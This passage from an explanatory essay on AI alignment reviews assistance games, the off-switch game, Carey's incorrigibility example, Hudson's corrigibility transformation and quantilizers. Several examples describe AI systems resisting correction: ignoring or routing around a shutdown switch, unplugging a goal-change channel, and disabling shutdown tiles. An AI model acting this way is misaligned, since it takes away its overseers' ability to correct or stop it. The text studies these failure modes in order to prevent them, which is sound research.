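If the successor can learn nothing more about her, this is the best it can do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot that will get no more evidence should act on the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. But the average makes sense only if those reward functions share a scale. The choice of units, which was harmless for Amin and Singh, therefore matters here. If the successor tripled every value in the reward function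 under which she hates the plan, –20 would become –60 and the average would fall to –4.

### Assistance games

The successor can usually learn more, because the principal is there to ask. An assistance game, like the one between the adult and the toddler, describes this situation. Formally, it has a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and probabilities for the next state given what both of them do at each step $t$. A parameter $\theta$, which only the human knows, fixes the reward they share. Each tries to maximize

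$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot's aim is always to get reward for the human. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which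 is 4.1 more.

The definition assumes that the human has a fixed $\theta$ and knows it. The toddler and the woman with three rankings for Saturday may not have a fixed $\theta$, so the game is at best an approximation for them.

### Deferring to a principal who errs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows good plans and stops bad ones. In the cigarette example, deferring to such a principal is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as acting at once.

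Deferring helps only because her decision depends on the plan's value. If she refused eight out of ten proposals regardless of their value, deferring would be worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

Now suppose she misjudges with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10-0.2e\times 20=8-12e,$$

so the successor stops deferring once $e$ exceeds one third. The limit falls as the successor becomes more confident that the plan is good.

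| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 – 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 – 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 – 10.1e | 2% |

A machine can be right to refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show him a big red off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

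Their own model of error is kinder to deference, because it assumes that people err less when more is at stake. With 80% confidence in the cigarette plan, the successor would then keep deferring until she was blocking the plan 37% of the time when it was good and allowing it 26% of the time when it was bad. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Deferring beats the best alternative by

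$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows a plan worth $U$, so $\pi'$ is how sharply that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The last term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, and the term before it is what the robot gains because her decisions track the plan's value.

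A designer might try to preserve deference by making the successor less confident than the evidence warrants, but this can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence, the designer holds the successor at 80%, and the principal errs 20% of the time. The successor defers, and the principal gets 7.4 on average instead of the 8.5 she would have got if it had acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

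When the principal is inconsistent, $e$ is the hardest number to find. Her behaviour alone does not reveal it, because a mistaken veto can look like an unusual preference. A persuasive successor can also win her approval without making her judgement more accurate.

### What obedience costs

A successor that always obeyed would not need to know $e$. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the disadvantage of always obeying. In its setup, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and she orders better actions more often than worse ones. The robot can obey, or it can treat all her orders so far as evidence of what she wants and do what seems best for her. If the robot's model is right, inferring what she wants never does worse on average than obeying, and it does better unless she always gives the best order. The less reliable she is, the larger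 the eventual advantage of inference, though the robot also learns from her more slowly.

This advantage can become a loss if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the smoker orders the successor to open the windows in January because she wants to get rid of the smell. If the model contains only pleasure, money and warmth, the successor sees no reason for the order and overrules her. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what matters to the principal should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

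Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to check whether its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulations, and fits its model to each order separately. A model with the right features can nearly always explain a single order, so if the fitted model would often have chosen something else, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and goes on obeying. This check helped robots with missing features, but it would not expose the smoker's present bias, because a model in which she simply likes smoking explains each order for cigarettes.

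### When the model behind the deference is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that deference disappears when people most need it. In his example, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot values the risky action at $2+52\theta$. The robot can learn only about $\theta$ from the human's orders, and the faulty formula favors the risky action for either value, so it takes that action whatever she orders. If $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50. The sign error and $\theta = 1$ occur together only 5% of the time, but the loss is large enough to make her expected result negative.

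An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the switch. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the principal can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. She gets 1 when the robot obeys, which happens nine times out of ten, and 0 when she shuts it down, for an average of 0.9. This still fails if the robot can take a route that stays out of the switch's reach.

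Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with trivial changes to the example. Suppose a design error makes the successor 99% sure that the cigarette plan is good, when the evidence supports only 80%, and the smoker misjudges 10% of the time. The successor expects 9.7 from acting and 8.9 from deferring, so it acts. At the 80% probability, acting is worth 4 on average and deferring is worth 6.8.

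The check on the first few orders cannot catch every such error. Carey imagines a robot that records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human chooses the good one every time, so the robot appears to predict her perfectly, but when it starts to act for itself, it performs the bad one.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that any design relies on something being right, and that a careful prior gives every serious possibility some probability. Carey replies that the successor would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He would rather rely on one small shutdown module whose code people could verify, and he thinks a system with such a module could probably be described as an assistance game. The two sides disagree mainly about how much has to be right before the principal can stop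 the machine.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, offer a partial defence from within the framework. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks remain. The shape she wants requires her to put the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that assumes she is working as if alone reasons that a block at the side is certain if she wants her shape and has an even chance if she wants the other. Seeing it therefore doubles the odds of her shape. If the robot began with a probability $b$ for that shape, it ends with

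$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then builds the other shape whatever she does.

A robot that expects her to communicate can do better, because it reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top to remove all doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the shape she wants. She can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning solves a restricted class of games in which one action can reveal the goal, while the general problem remains intractable.

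This appears to conflict with Milli and Dragan's advice not to assume that people are teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot becomes more responsive to the human even if the assumption is false. However, it can also make slightly more mistakes. If 30% of people want the first shape and nobody is teaching, a robot that expects no teaching is wrong for that 30%. A robot that expects teaching is wrong for 35%, the half of the other 70% who happen to put a block at the side. People can learn to prevent the second robot's mistakes, though a toddler might not.

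### Building correctability in separately

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Besides uncertainty about values, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also describes making the system indifferent to shutdown or having it plan as though shutdown would never happen. Carey tried a simple version of indifference, in which the robot earns as much by shutting down as it would have expected to earn by carrying on. The robot accepted shutdown if avoiding the switch left it slightly worse off, but avoided the switch if it could gain a little by doing so, for instance by reusing the parts.

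*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) rebuilds the goal so that accepting changes is always the best choice. Suppose a successor's goal has not been rebuilt this way. Its plan is worth 10 by that goal, but only 6 if it lets people replace the goal halfway through. Unplugging the channel people use to send changes would reduce the value only to 9, so the successor unplugs it.

Hudson's construction first gives the successor a free way to refuse changes, so that it no longer has any reason to pay for unplugging the channel. The new goal then scores each action by what the old goal predicts if the successor refuses, whether or not it really does, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

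$$R_C(s,a)=Q(s,a\text{ while refusing changes})+\delta\ \text{ if it accepts.}$$

With a bonus of 0.1, carrying on and accepting scores 10.1, carrying on and refusing scores 10, and unplugging the channel while accepting scores 9.1, so the successor carries on and accepts. It considers only the score of its present action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself. Until somebody sends a change, the successor performs as well as before, provided that the world does not react to which goal it has. An extended version covers agents that the successor builds by penalizing the creation of any that lack the property, but the designer must know which actions would create such agents.

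In a small simulated grid, an agent could disable tiles that sometimes shut it down on the way to its target. Some shutdowns came from the proper channel and others did not. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper tiles, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In another test, where the change replaced the agent's goal, the transformed agents came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting changes also worked well. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in large systems. It also does not prevent harm done before a change arrives, or stop an agent from blocking changes when doing so has no downside for the agent.

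The case for building in correctability separately is that the smoker can then stop the successor even if it has completely misunderstood her. But the designer still has to decide what counts as the proper channel for corrections. If her instructions at ten at night count as much as those at nine in the morning, she can change the successor's goal twice a day. The designer could let her shut it down at any hour but require her to confirm a new goal the next morning, which would deliberately favour her morning self.

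### How far assistance games scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes so much computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house in a version of *Minecraft*, and an assistant that has never seen the plan tries to help. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

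A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next moves, and a search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose what to build. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses not used in training.

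| Builder | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the basic PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With the best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections too. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

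This is good evidence that a large number of possible goals need not be an obstacle. It does not test a confused principal, because each player had one definite house in mind and could see when a block was wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues say that an accurate model of the human is essential, and they built theirs partly by imitating real players. A model of the smoker built this way would reproduce her choices without identifying which ones were mistakes.

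Later work extends the framework in other ways. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to conversation, with the user's possible intentions written in ordinary language. The assistant asks a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. In the cigarette example, asking a principal who errs 10% of the time raises the expected value from 4 to 6.8, so the assistant should ask if her time and annoyance amount to less than 2.8. The tests deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a human and an assistant can each learn from repeated play. Their joint performance is guaranteed to approach a fixed fraction of what the best pair of strategies would have achieved.

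### Acting only where plausible values agree

A successor that trusts neither its averages nor its principal's answers can limit itself to actions that are good under every plausible value function. It can test the smoke alarm, since the smoker would want it to work whether she likes smoking or wants to quit. It can also rule out some options without knowing her values. Milli and colleagues call an action dominated if no possible set of preferences makes it the best choice. For example, a nicotine patch is dominated if it costs more and works less well than another.

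Acting only when the accounts agree requires no common scale or estimate of $e$, but it often permits few actions. The two accounts of the smoker differ on whether to throw out her cigarettes, so the successor does nothing, and she forgoes the 4 that acting would have been worth.

The rule also depends on which accounts count as plausible. If the successor ignores accounts with a probability below 25%, it disregards the one under which she hates the plan, so it throws the cigarettes out. If it ignores only those below 10%, it takes that account into consideration and leaves the cigarettes alone. As with Bernheim and Rangel's frames, each account the designer adds can only remove permissions.

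A designer can instead limit which decisions the successor makes alone. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and values would lead her to share its preferences between any two actions. That condition is very strict, but for a limited set of decisions, an agent with somewhat different values can still be worth using if it knows more than she does. People hire financial advisers on these terms, even though the adviser wants to earn fees that the client would rather not pay.

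The smoker could therefore let the successor choose her electricity tariff and keep the decision about cigarettes for herself. Herrmann and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may also face decisions its principal would not have faced, because it has options that she lacks. An assessment based on her usual decisions may not cover these new ones.

### Optimizing less hard

When the successor does act alone and chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good, and its estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.9. A more capable successor can consider more plans, so its chosen plan will fall further short of its estimate.

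This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant's essay for MIRI distinguishes four:

- Regressional Goodhart is the selection of random error. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will find them less good than the general trend suggested.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the estimate was accurate. The smoker may be happier on evenings when she meets fewer smokers, but the plan that scores best on this measure has her meet nobody.
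- Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal go together but changing one does not change the other. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent manipulates the measure, as a tobacco company might if it knew what the successor looked for.

If the successor knows how its estimates go wrong, it can correct for random error. In an example from MIRI, true values have a variance of 1, and each estimate is exactly 10 too high or too low. An estimate of 10.5 almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, because the other possibility, 20.5, is extremely unlikely. But this correction needs an accurate model of the errors, and a successor that has misunderstood its principal doesn't have one.

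A quantilizer needs less information. The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, for which the average error in the estimates is at most $c$. The quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $f$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its trusted probability. In the worst case, all the error lies in the part it keeps, so

$$\text{expected overestimation}\le\frac{c}{f}.$$

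With $c=0.01$ and $f=0.1$, the bound is 0.1. Suppose the trusted distribution contains a thousand equally likely plans, and the successor's estimates are right for all but one, which it overrates by 10. The average error is then 0.01. If the overrated plan ranks first, a maximizer always chooses it and is wrong by 10. The quantilizer picks at random from the hundred highest-rated plans, so even without identifying the overrated plan, it chooses that plan only 1% of the time and has an expected error of 0.1.

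The bound applies to a single choice. If the successor draws from the same hundred plans a hundred times, it has a 63% chance of picking the bad one at least once. The bound also loosens as $f$ shrinks, and a designer may be tempted to reduce $f$ because a smaller fraction seems to give better results. At $f=0.001$ the bound is 10, and the quantilizer has become a maximizer.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask where the trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate $c$. The distribution could come from the principal's own behaviour, but the smoker has a cigarette on eight evenings out of ten. If the successor's estimates share her bias, keeping the top tenth will not remove the smoking. A distribution based on what sensible people do for their friends might be safer, but someone would have to decide which people count as sensible.

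A quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. One of the hundred best plans might be to write a faster program that maximizes the estimate, and the rule would not require that program to choose at random.
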